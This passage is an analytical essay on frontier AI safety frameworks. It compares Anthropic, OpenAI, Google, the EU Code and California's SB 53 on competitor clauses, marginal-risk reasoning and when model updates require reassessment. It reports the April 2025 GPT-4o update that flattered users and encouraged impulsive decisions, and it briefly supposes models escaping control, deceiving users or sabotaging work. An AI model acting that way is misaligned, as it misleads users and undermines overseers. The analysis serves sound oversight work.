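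The weakest step, about Anthropic's own importance, holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it and the good it does by staying at the frontier outweighs the danger it adds. Both may be true, but every developer has a commercial interest in believing the same about itself.

Karnofsky offers another reason, which doesn't depend on rivals' behaviour in the same way. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below those thresholds, while believing that Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls. This is convincing, since people look less hard for a result that will hurt them. It is also an argument for letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would have relieved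 the pressure while keeping the commitment to pause.

### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke the promise after many people had relied on it when making important decisions. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the exception for rivals was in the published text, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. His answer applies better to people who relied on the promise after October 2024, because anyone who did so in 2023 would have found only the emergency exception.

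Anthropic could have kept the promise and invoked the exception when it needed to. METR, a research organisation that developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, had proposed that a company invoking such an exception should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Supporters of waiting hoped that this admission would alarm the public. Karnofsky expected the public to ignore it, and other companies to learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought it better to revise the promise early and openly, particularly as he did not think the models of the day posed a high risk.

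A more practical complaint is that nobody can now tell when Anthropic has failed to meet its commitments. The old levels forced the company to provide the safeguards or admit that it hadn't. Mowshowitz argues that under version 3, Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument, and that a company that wants to release a model badly enough can always convince itself. Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

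Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text ensures the new documents will be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare the companies' actual reports, and that missing a public goal will embarrass managers and count against them in performance reviews. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone in the company knew that its leaders backed the goal, and that the threat of a pause added little. He also suggests that people do better with ambitious goals they can reach than with goals that are probably out of reach.

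This is a fair defence of the Roadmap, because its goals have dates and a reviewer can check whether Anthropic met them. But the goals measure the company's effort, and it could meet every one and still release a model that was too dangerous. For the release decision itself, Mowshowitz is right that a duty to publish an argument needs someone else to judge it, or at least a statement in advance of what would defeat it.

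The state laws make this harder, because firmer promises in a framework give New York's attorney general more to enforce. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic called its Roadmap items "goals" for that reason. There is no direct evidence that it did, but any developer's lawyer would notice the incentive.

Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the retreat without adding the reports and roadmaps. Anthropic was not the first to raise the problem of rivals. Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a collective-action problem in February 2025, and OpenAI added a clause about competitors that April. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, by the time of the rewrite, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. But Anthropic had made the clearest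 promise, so it had the most to withdraw.

If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and Williams and Freund say that it is doing less than its own argument calls for. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. But that also counts against the rewrite, because legislators will find it harder to require level 4 security if no company adopts it.

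Even so, Williams and Freund narrowly side with Anthropic, after a rather negative first reaction. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

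Their argument justifies dropping a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but they acknowledge that it doesn't justify making so few promises that Anthropic could keep. They say the company could have guaranteed a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. A company writing a framework today could make fixed promises of that kind, commit to safeguards it has already shown it can run, and set dated goals rather than promises for engineering whose outcome is uncertain.

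### The argument from marginal risk

The dispute involves a general argument about marginal risk that developers well beyond Anthropic use. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models already cause. The argument is that if anyone can download a model that explains a dangerous technique, a second model that refuses to explain it protects almost nobody and may inconvenience chemists with legitimate questions.

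This reasoning about marginal risk is sound for a single decision but can be disastrous when everyone uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable, poorly guarded models and an attacker needs only one. If one company fixes its model, the attacker goes to another, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the total risk stays high until all five fix their models.

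The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Suppose instead that each of the five companies runs an independent 1% chance per year that its model escapes control and causes a catastrophe. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. A company that fixed its model would lower this by about one percentage point, to 3.9%, even if its rivals changed nothing, so their carelessness doesn't justify leaving the model unfixed. Google's framework reflects this difference. It lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the things to consider for misuse, but not for deployment safeguards against misalignment or automated research.

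Marginal reasoning can also undo the fixed baselines described in the previous section. OpenAI considers the risk from other companies' current models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A model can therefore count as High because it far exceeds the tools of 2021, but then need less protection because rivals' models also far exceed them.

A reviewer faced with a marginal-risk argument should ask whether the other model is as capable, whether the same attackers could get it as easily, and whether its developer could still fix it. Nobody can recall published weights, but a company that runs its model on its own servers could add a filter next week.

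Anthropic has the best rules for disclosing a marginal-risk argument. It must say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies proceeding partly on the basis of marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, it also needs approval from above the chief executive.

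### Clauses about competitors

| Developer | When the clause applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may reduce its own safeguards in that area, on conditions |
| Anthropic, when ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
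| Anthropic, among careful rivals | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | It must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| Google | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | It may treat the risk added by its own release as probably low |

OpenAI's conditions are that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, that the company admits the change publicly, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, with information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the section good but doubted that OpenAI would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, as promised. It suggested that the clause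 might at least make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival sets a low standard, because the rival is by definition careless. If other companies copied the clause, each could keep its safeguards just above the next company's, and standards across the industry would gradually fall. OpenAI could also avoid the conditions, which apply only when it formally adjusts its requirements. Its ordinary test of whether safeguards are sufficient already includes the risk from rivals' models, and OpenAI has no duty to announce this.

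Anthropic's clauses, in Appendix A of its policy, look stricter because they can oblige it to delay. But "highly capable" here means past the automated-research threshold, so the clauses don't apply below it. Mowshowitz notes that they also leave out the most likely case, a close competitor with weaker safeguards. In cases the clauses don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. Under a further clause, if a competitor has a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

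Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it is sure that a rival is careless, so when in doubt it keeps them. Anthropic has to delay only if it is sure that its rivals are careful or far behind, so when in doubt it is free to proceed. Companies are usually in doubt, because they know little about one another's unreleased models. Karnofsky also says that rivals are hard to observe, and describes the clauses as a signal of intentions with fairly small benefits and downsides.

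Google's framework has no separate clause on competitors. Google considers rivals as part of its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable, and it may also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. The framework doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on either comparison. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability, and these comparisons are a good example.

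### The EU Code's rule

The EU's Code contains the kind of fixed promise that Anthropic gave up. Measure 4.2 (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*) commits signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The measure has no exception based on what competitors do.

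Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, so each has accepted a condition for release in Europe that is firmer than parts of its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says that the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. It makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, so a reviewer should check any use of the competitor clause against this framework.

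The promise fixes what must happen when a risk is unacceptable, but the signatory defines "acceptable". It could try to define the term by comparison with other models, and some of the Code's wording supports this. The Code refers to risks "stemming from the model", which could mean only the risk the model adds, and it suggests studying the abilities of other models on the market. One provision explicitly adopts this marginal reasoning by exempting a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

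That exemption is also the best argument against reading a marginal-risk exception into the rest of the text. The drafters wrote an explicit exception, limited it to security and to models that nobody can recall, and put nothing similar in Measure 4.2. A signatory must also justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and showing that other models are worse doesn't do that. The better reading is that a signatory may consider rivals' models when estimating how much harm a release would cause, but may not use them to excuse a risk that its own criteria rule out.

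Even for that limited use, the signatory must state in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. One obvious condition is a competitor fixing its safeguards. If that happened, the signatory would have to assess its own model again.

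## Deciding whether an update needs a new assessment

A rival's new safeguards can put an old assessment out of date, but more often the cause is a change the developer makes to its own model. A full assessment takes weeks (the EU's Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods), so a company that changes its chatbot every month can't repeat it each time. The company needs a rule for deciding which changes require new assessment work. Which earlier model it compares the update with, and whether the work must finish before users get the change, matter as much as what triggers the work.

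### The EU Code's rule

The most detailed rule is Measure 7.6 of the Code, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It starts from the justification that the developer gave in its Model Report for thinking the model's risks acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification, it must carry out a full assessment and update the report. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

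1. One of the conditions under which the developer said its justification would fail has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what its setting allows it to do) have changed or will change materially. The Code mentions further post-training, additional tools and more run-time computing.
3. People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
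4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments cast doubt on whether the test results hold outside the laboratory, materially improve the available test methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Several of these triggers for reassessment can arise without any action by the developer. If researchers find a prompting method that greatly improves the performance of existing models, the developer may have to reassess a model it hasn't changed since release. An accident involving another company's similar model can also make a reassessment necessary.

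The list doesn't mention changes to safeguards, but it only gives examples. If the developer accepted a risk because a filter blocked certain questions, loosening the filter undermines that justification. A careful developer would state in the Model Report, in advance, when the justification would fail (for instance, if the filter catches less than 95% of the developer's test attacks). Staff could then check a later change against that condition instead of arguing about whether the change is material.

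The deadline depends on what prompted the update. A developer that discovers a problem has a reasonable time to finish the update, but one that deliberately changes the model must finish the full assessment before putting the change on the market.

In a full assessment, the developer may reuse any earlier findings that still hold. For example, if it gives a model web access, it could keep the results of tests of what the model knows unaided and repeat the tests in which a live search might help an attacker. Between full assessments, the Code requires lighter checks, such as automated tests, at points that the developer sets out and justifies in its framework. The developer may define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, run-time computing or affordances. A worrying result leads to deeper investigation or a full assessment.

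The Code also has a regular refresh. A developer must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every risk that the developer has identified.

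A model that has had several minor updates still needs its six-monthly refresh, even if none of them was large enough to trigger a reassessment, because the exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially". This makes the refresh the Code's main protection against the combined effect of small changes.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework weakens that protection. It commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether to update the report, and says no update is needed if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". It doesn't mention propensities or affordances here, or say that the assessment of a deliberate change must finish before release. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework, so OpenAI's internal text may follow the Code more closely, but a reviewer should check.

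### California's "substantially modified"

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law leaves large developers to define the phrase in their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the report, but they don't need a framework, so they may never have to say how they interpret the phrase.

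An older California law defines a "substantial modification" as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. It requires developers of generative AI to document their training data, and to do so again for each such modification, according to the digest of SB 53 published by CalMatters. If a court applied that definition to SB 53, adding web access would probably count, because it materially changes what the product can do. A developer could reply that the older law concerns an AI "system or service" while SB 53 concerns a "model", and that a model with a new tool is still the same model.

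The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, though both are possible. If a change makes a large developer's last summary of catastrophic risk misleading, the public needs a new summary, even if the weights have not changed.

However, SB 53 does not necessarily require new tests when a developer substantially modifies a model; it requires a report. The developer could comply with this part of the law by publishing a report that explains why its earlier assessment still holds. Anthropic proposed a similar federal rule, under which developers would update their system cards when they substantially modify a model.

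### The developers' own triggers

Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether a new assessment is needed, staff run a shorter check after each round of post-training. They consider the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may add quick versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

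The requirement that a gain must bear on the justification saves work when, for example, a model has only become better at translation. A sensible reader of the EU Code would probably reach the same result by asking whether the gain was material to any risk. The more serious gap is that Google's rule covers only what a model can do, and Google schedules the check for the end of training. The rule prescribes no check when a developer adds a tool or weakens a filter without any training.

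OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers more kinds of change. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report, an internal document on how its protections limit a risk. For example, it covers a significant change in a model's deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. It also covers minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) if their capabilities have increased by an "unexpectedly significant" amount. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who review its test results, decides unclear cases.

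The word "unexpectedly" is a problem because nobody can discover an unexpected gain without testing for it. The OpenAI governance framework says only that the company "may from time to time" run lighter checks, for example when it releases an updated model. OpenAI could close this gap with little extra work by committing to run the checks on every update, since they are automated.

The rule also works poorly for cyberattack, where Astra is already at the top of OpenAI's scale. Once a Safeguards Report covers that threshold, a more dangerous version of Astra has no higher threshold to reach, so the general rule would not apply to it. OpenAI's examples would still cover a new frontier model or a major new feature, but might not cover a steady series of small improvements.

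Anthropic no longer links its reports to each release. Between its regular Risk Reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It doesn't define "significantly". The comparison is sensible, because an update isn't exempt merely because it resembles the version just before it. But a system card counts as a public analysis, so even a card with little detail can raise the level of capability that the next model must significantly exceed to require a separate analysis.

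A weakened safeguard doesn't set off this trigger. Anthropic must make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes to the safeguards it described in a Risk Report don't significantly increase the risk. It must also track noteworthy departures from those safeguards, and it generally discloses them in the next report. Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each may leave out the 30 days before publication, so the public might not learn about a weakened safeguard for about seven months.

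Anthropic has sometimes been more definite. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the first such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Whether a model "clearly exceeds" Opus 4.5 is still a judgment, but outsiders can at least compare the two models' scores.

### Triggers based on computing and time

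Earlier frameworks used numerical thresholds. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, defined as either a 4-fold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing unless a senior officer ordered an assessment. In 2024 Google aimed to test its models at every 6-fold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It designed its tests to give enough advance warning to cover the gap between rounds of testing.

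The "effective scale-up" in Anthropic's automated-research threshold is growth in effective compute. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performs as well as the earlier one would have with four times the training computation. At the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a 4-fold increase would take about seven and a half months (log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 of a year), and a 6-fold increase almost ten. The time limits would therefore usually have passed before effective compute had grown that much.

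The measure left out important sources of improvement. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and called the method an open research question. It had no comparable measure for fine-tuning, better prompting or software that lets a model use tools, so it counted those improvements in months. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. Giving a model ten times as long to think can also improve its results without using any extra training compute.

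The time limits had a different drawback. Anthropic originally allowed three months between rounds of testing, and in October 2024 it admitted finishing one round three days late. Its staff had used the extra days to improve elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic decided that the short interval encouraged frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to show the 6-fold safety margin its policy required, because it could not predict such margins with confidence.

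Anthropic dropped the 4-fold trigger in its 2026 rewrite and now uses the calendar only to schedule its Risk Reports. Google has removed both of its old figures from its current rule. Both companies had good reasons to stop relying on training computation, but outsiders lost a simple way to check compliance. Anyone with the dates could see that Anthropic was three days late, but outsiders cannot easily show that a company misapplied the word "significantly". A fixed interval is still useful alongside a judgment about capability, which is how the EU Code uses its six-month interval.

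### The shortcut for similarly safe models

Developers also release many models that are no more dangerous than ones they have already assessed, such as cheaper versions for simple tasks. Appendix 2 of the Code (in the Future of Life Institute's copy) lets them skip some of the work if they can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. They have to show this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify to skip work on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

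The reference model must meet three criteria:

- It has been through a full assessment, with acceptable results and a Model Report that the AI Office has received, or it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. Another company's model qualifies only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
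- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. After identifying the risks, it must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of both general ability and the specific danger, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. It has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

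If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to use independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model to study it after release. Nor does the developer have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer may also skip the six-monthly refresh. It still has to identify the risks, run the comparison and justify the result to the AI Office in a Model Report.

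The exception for older models is generous, because a model can serve as a reference even if no one has ever assessed it under the Code. But the exception matters less each year. A model that scores no higher than the most advanced models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, is now far from the frontier.

The better reading of the Code is that a developer cannot use model A to excuse model B from the full process and then use B to excuse C, even if the gain at each step is minor. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full process, and the Code describes a model that used the shortcut as having skipped or reduced parts of it. Model C therefore has to be compared with A.

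A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after a serious incident. The developer then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped, which is a long time to rely on a comparison with a model that has turned out to be unsafe. But if the incident also gives reasonable grounds to doubt the newer model's own justification, Measure 7.6 requires a reassessment within a reasonable time, and the developer shouldn't assume it has the full six months.

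### Changes made by other companies

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can also change the model's risk. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, the company becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's legal duties. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission describes the criterion as indicative, which leaves room for judgment in unusual cases.

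Few modifications come close to meeting the Commission's criterion. A firm that uses 10^22 operations to teach the larger model about insurance law has used one three-thousandth of the original computation. But a modification that takes little computation can still be dangerous. Anthropic noted in 2025 that if it released a model's weights, its tests of the model's safeguards might be impossible to pass, because people could probably remove the safeguards easily by fine-tuning. Someone who removed them with little computation would not become a provider under the Commission's criterion.

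The original developer therefore has to anticipate such changes. The Code requires it to test safeguards against fine-tuning attacks if its decision depends on those safeguards. OpenAI adapts its tests to the access users will get, and may fine-tune a model itself if it plans to release the weights. When weights are published, the assessment before release is the last one that can prevent harm.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer's own updates. The Commission treats further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it uses. Measure 7.6 determines when a signatory has to reassess.

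### Five updates under five rules

In this invented example, a developer assessed a frontier model in January. Testers gave the model no web access and one minute to think about each question, and the developer accepted the remaining risk partly because of a chemistry filter. The developer now plans five updates. The first is a newly trained checkpoint that scores 9 points higher on a test of biological laboratory work. The second gives the model web access, and the third raises its thinking time to ten minutes per question. The fourth is a smaller distilled model that scores slightly below the original on every test. The fifth loosens the chemistry filter. The table shows what each rule would require.

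| Update | EU Code | SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Reassess before release | Probably a new report | Separate analysis if significantly more capable than all models already analysed | Assess if it could reach a threshold not yet addressed, or if the gain is unexpectedly large | Short check; full assessment if the gain could undermine the justification |
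| Web access | Reassess before release if the change is material | Unclear, as the weights are the same | Separate analysis only if the tool makes the model significantly more capable | Assess if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | No check prescribed without new training |
| Tenfold run-time computing | Reassess before release if the change is material | Unclear, as the weights are the same | Separate analysis only if the extra time makes the model significantly more capable | Assess if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | No check prescribed without new training |
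| Distilled model | Assess, with less work if it is similarly safe | No report if it is a separate model below 10^26 operations; otherwise unclear | No separate analysis | Assess only if it is unexpectedly capable | Short check possible; full assessment unlikely |
| Loosened filter | Reassess before release, since the justification relied on the filter | Unclear, as the weights are the same | Disclose a noteworthy change, generally in the next Risk Report | Assess if the Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies | No new capability assessment |

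The rules agree most about the new checkpoint and least about the changes that don't alter the weights. Some of those differences would not matter if the January tests had allowed web access and ten minutes of thinking, because the results would then have covered both updates. Google tries to test models with the tools and computing power that finished products will probably have, and OpenAI tests at its most capable settings. The developer in this example did not test this way, so it has no test results for the product it is about to release.

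A company subject to several of these rules would do best to adopt the Code's trigger for all its models, and to consider a new SB 53 report whenever it reassesses one. If it decides an update needs no reassessment, it should record the reason and the date. The Code already requires signatories to track the key decisions in their risk assessments, and a reviewer can learn a lot from which updates a company chose not to test.

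### How small steps escape notice

Even a good trigger can fail if the developer compares each update with the previous version instead of the last fully assessed model. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and any score may be off by 3 points either way. The developer then releases eight updates, each of which adds 2 points. Each gain is smaller than the error, so the staff conclude every time that nothing has changed, even though the final model scores 76, which is 16 points higher than the last fully assessed model.

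The remedy is to compare each update with the last fully assessed model. The gap is then 2 points after one update, 4 after two and 6 after three. Each score has an error of 3 points, so if the two errors are independent, the error in the difference between the scores is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The developer would therefore investigate after the third update, when the gain exceeds this error. It could notice the gain sooner by running the test several times and averaging the scores, which reduces random error.

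Google explicitly uses this comparison, measuring each new version against the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. Anthropic did the same under its old policy, and under its current one it compares a model with all the models it has publicly analysed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't specify a baseline for minor updates, so a reviewer of an OpenAI model should ask which version OpenAI compared it with.

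Changes of different kinds can also add up, and no single score will show their combined effect. Web access, longer thinking and a looser filter might each make little difference alone, but together they could let an attacker find a dangerous method, work through its difficulties and get the answer past the filter. The developer should test the product as users will receive it, including every change since the last full assessment.

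### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how changes can combine after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

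The automated tests before release looked good, and so did a trial in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the cause, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if user trials went well. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle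 changes.

The episode was far less serious than the harms that safety frameworks cover, but it shows a weakness in their triggers for a new assessment. The update changed the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. Google's and Anthropic's triggers depend on capability, and those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised on April 15, mostly did too. The EU Code, published that July, lists a material change in propensities as a trigger, but sycophancy would count only if it was relevant to a systemic risk such as harmful manipulation.

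An update that made a model more willing to deceive its users or sabotage their work could go through the same checks and again show unchanged capability scores, satisfied users and a few uneasy testers. Developers should therefore test behaviour as well as capability on every update, and hold the release to investigate when testers are uneasy.

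## Carrying out the risk assessment

A full assessment starts with a general worry, for example that a model could help criminals attack a water company, and turns it into an estimate that the developer can compare with its thresholds. Commitments 2 and 3 of the EU's Code set out the steps, and Appendix 3 adds standards for the tests. Each step produces something the next one needs, so the order is useful outside Europe too.

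### From a list of risks to an estimate

These are the Code's steps, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, with the water company as an invented example.

1. **Identify the risks.** Staff list the large-scale risks the model could pose, drawing on what they know about it and similar models, on past incidents and on information from the AI Office. They study the nature and sources of each one and decide which apply. The four risks that the Code specifies stay on the list in any case. This step produces the list of risks to analyse.
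2. **Write scenarios.** For each risk, staff describe who does what with the model and how harm follows. In the example, a criminal group with two competent programmers uses the model to break into a regional water company and stop its pumps.
3. **Gather outside information.** Staff search the literature and incident databases, interview experts, and look at what other models on the market can do. They may also check the training data for signs of tampering. The product is a picture of the world without the model, including how many groups attack water companies and how often they succeed.
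4. **Evaluate the model.** Testers measure its capabilities, propensities and affordances. The Code also requires open-ended testing, to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.
5. **Model the risk.** Analysts connect the measurements to the scenario, step by step, to show how a change in the model's ability would change the harm.
6. **Estimate likelihood and severity.** The result may be a rating, a matrix or a probability distribution.

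To illustrate the last two steps, suppose that 20 groups attack water companies each year, that 1% of them succeed, and that a successful attack does €50 million of damage. The expected damage without the model is 20 × 0.01 × €50 million = €10 million a year. If half the groups used the model and it tripled their chance of success, the expected damage would rise to (10 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.03) × €50 million = €20 million a year, so the model would add €10 million a year.

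Only one of these figures, the tripling, comes from testing, and even that is inferred from test scores. The number of attackers comes from outside information, and the share who would use the model is a forecast. A developer that publishes only test scores therefore leaves out most of its estimate. The Code accepts a rating such as "moderate" instead of figures, but a reviewer should still ask what assumptions led to the rating.

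A careful risk assessment can still be wrong if it relies on a mistaken assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that the company later raised that risk rating. More testing of the model's knowledge of biology would not have revealed the mistake.

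### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest tests, and a developer can run them automatically on every version of a model. Testers might ask the model which step of a laboratory protocol contains an error, then compare its score with that of experts. If the model does badly even after testers have tried hard to help it do well, it probably lacks the knowledge. A high score is harder to interpret, because someone who can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

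In agent tasks, testers give the model tools and a goal, and check whether it reaches the goal. These tests work particularly well for cyberattacks, because a computer can confirm whether a break-in succeeded. They can also measure each stage of an attack separately. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 model had improved at finding software flaws but was far behind the company's stronger Mythos 5 at exploiting them. However, agent tasks tend to be shorter and tidier than real operations, often with no defenders watching. A model might do well on them and fail against a real company, or fail on a badly built task that a real attacker could have avoided.

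In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try whatever seems promising. Because they can follow up a strange answer, they are more likely than a fixed test to find a danger nobody predicted. But red-teaming doesn't reliably measure how often a model gives dangerous answers. If five virologists find nothing in a week, the model may be harmless or they may have needed more time.

Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe, because they compare people who have the model with people who don't. They are slow and expensive, so they are usually small, and their results are often inconclusive. Suppose that 20 people attempt a laboratory task with the model and 20 without it, and that 9 succeed with it and 4 without. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53 points, so the model may have helped a great deal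 or not at all. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 12 to 38 points, and the developer could be fairly sure that the model helps.

Since the methods fail in different ways, developers combine them. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview using expert red-teaming, two uplift trials (one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario), and automated tests for both of its weapons thresholds. Weak performance by a model on all of these would be much better evidence of safety than weak performance on any one.

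### Bringing out the model's full ability

A developer needs to know what a determined user could get a model to do, but a test only shows what the model did under that test's conditions. Testers close some of this gap through elicitation, which includes improving the instructions, supplying tools, allowing more thinking time, fine-tuning the model on similar tasks and letting it try repeatedly. Repetition alone can change a result, because a model that succeeds in 1 attempt in 10 will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Repeated attempts help an attacker who can tell which one worked. This is usually easy in hacking and much harder in biology, where checking one answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

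Under Appendix 3 of the Code, testers should at least match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage. A few days of clever prompting may be enough to match a novice, but testers would have to assume that a state programme has good engineers, plenty of computing power and months to work.

Testers also need a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Otherwise a refusal would count as a failure, even if the model could do the task. This matters because attackers may find a way past the refusals, thieves could retrain stolen weights, and the developer may loosen a filter a few months later. Testing without safeguards also shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

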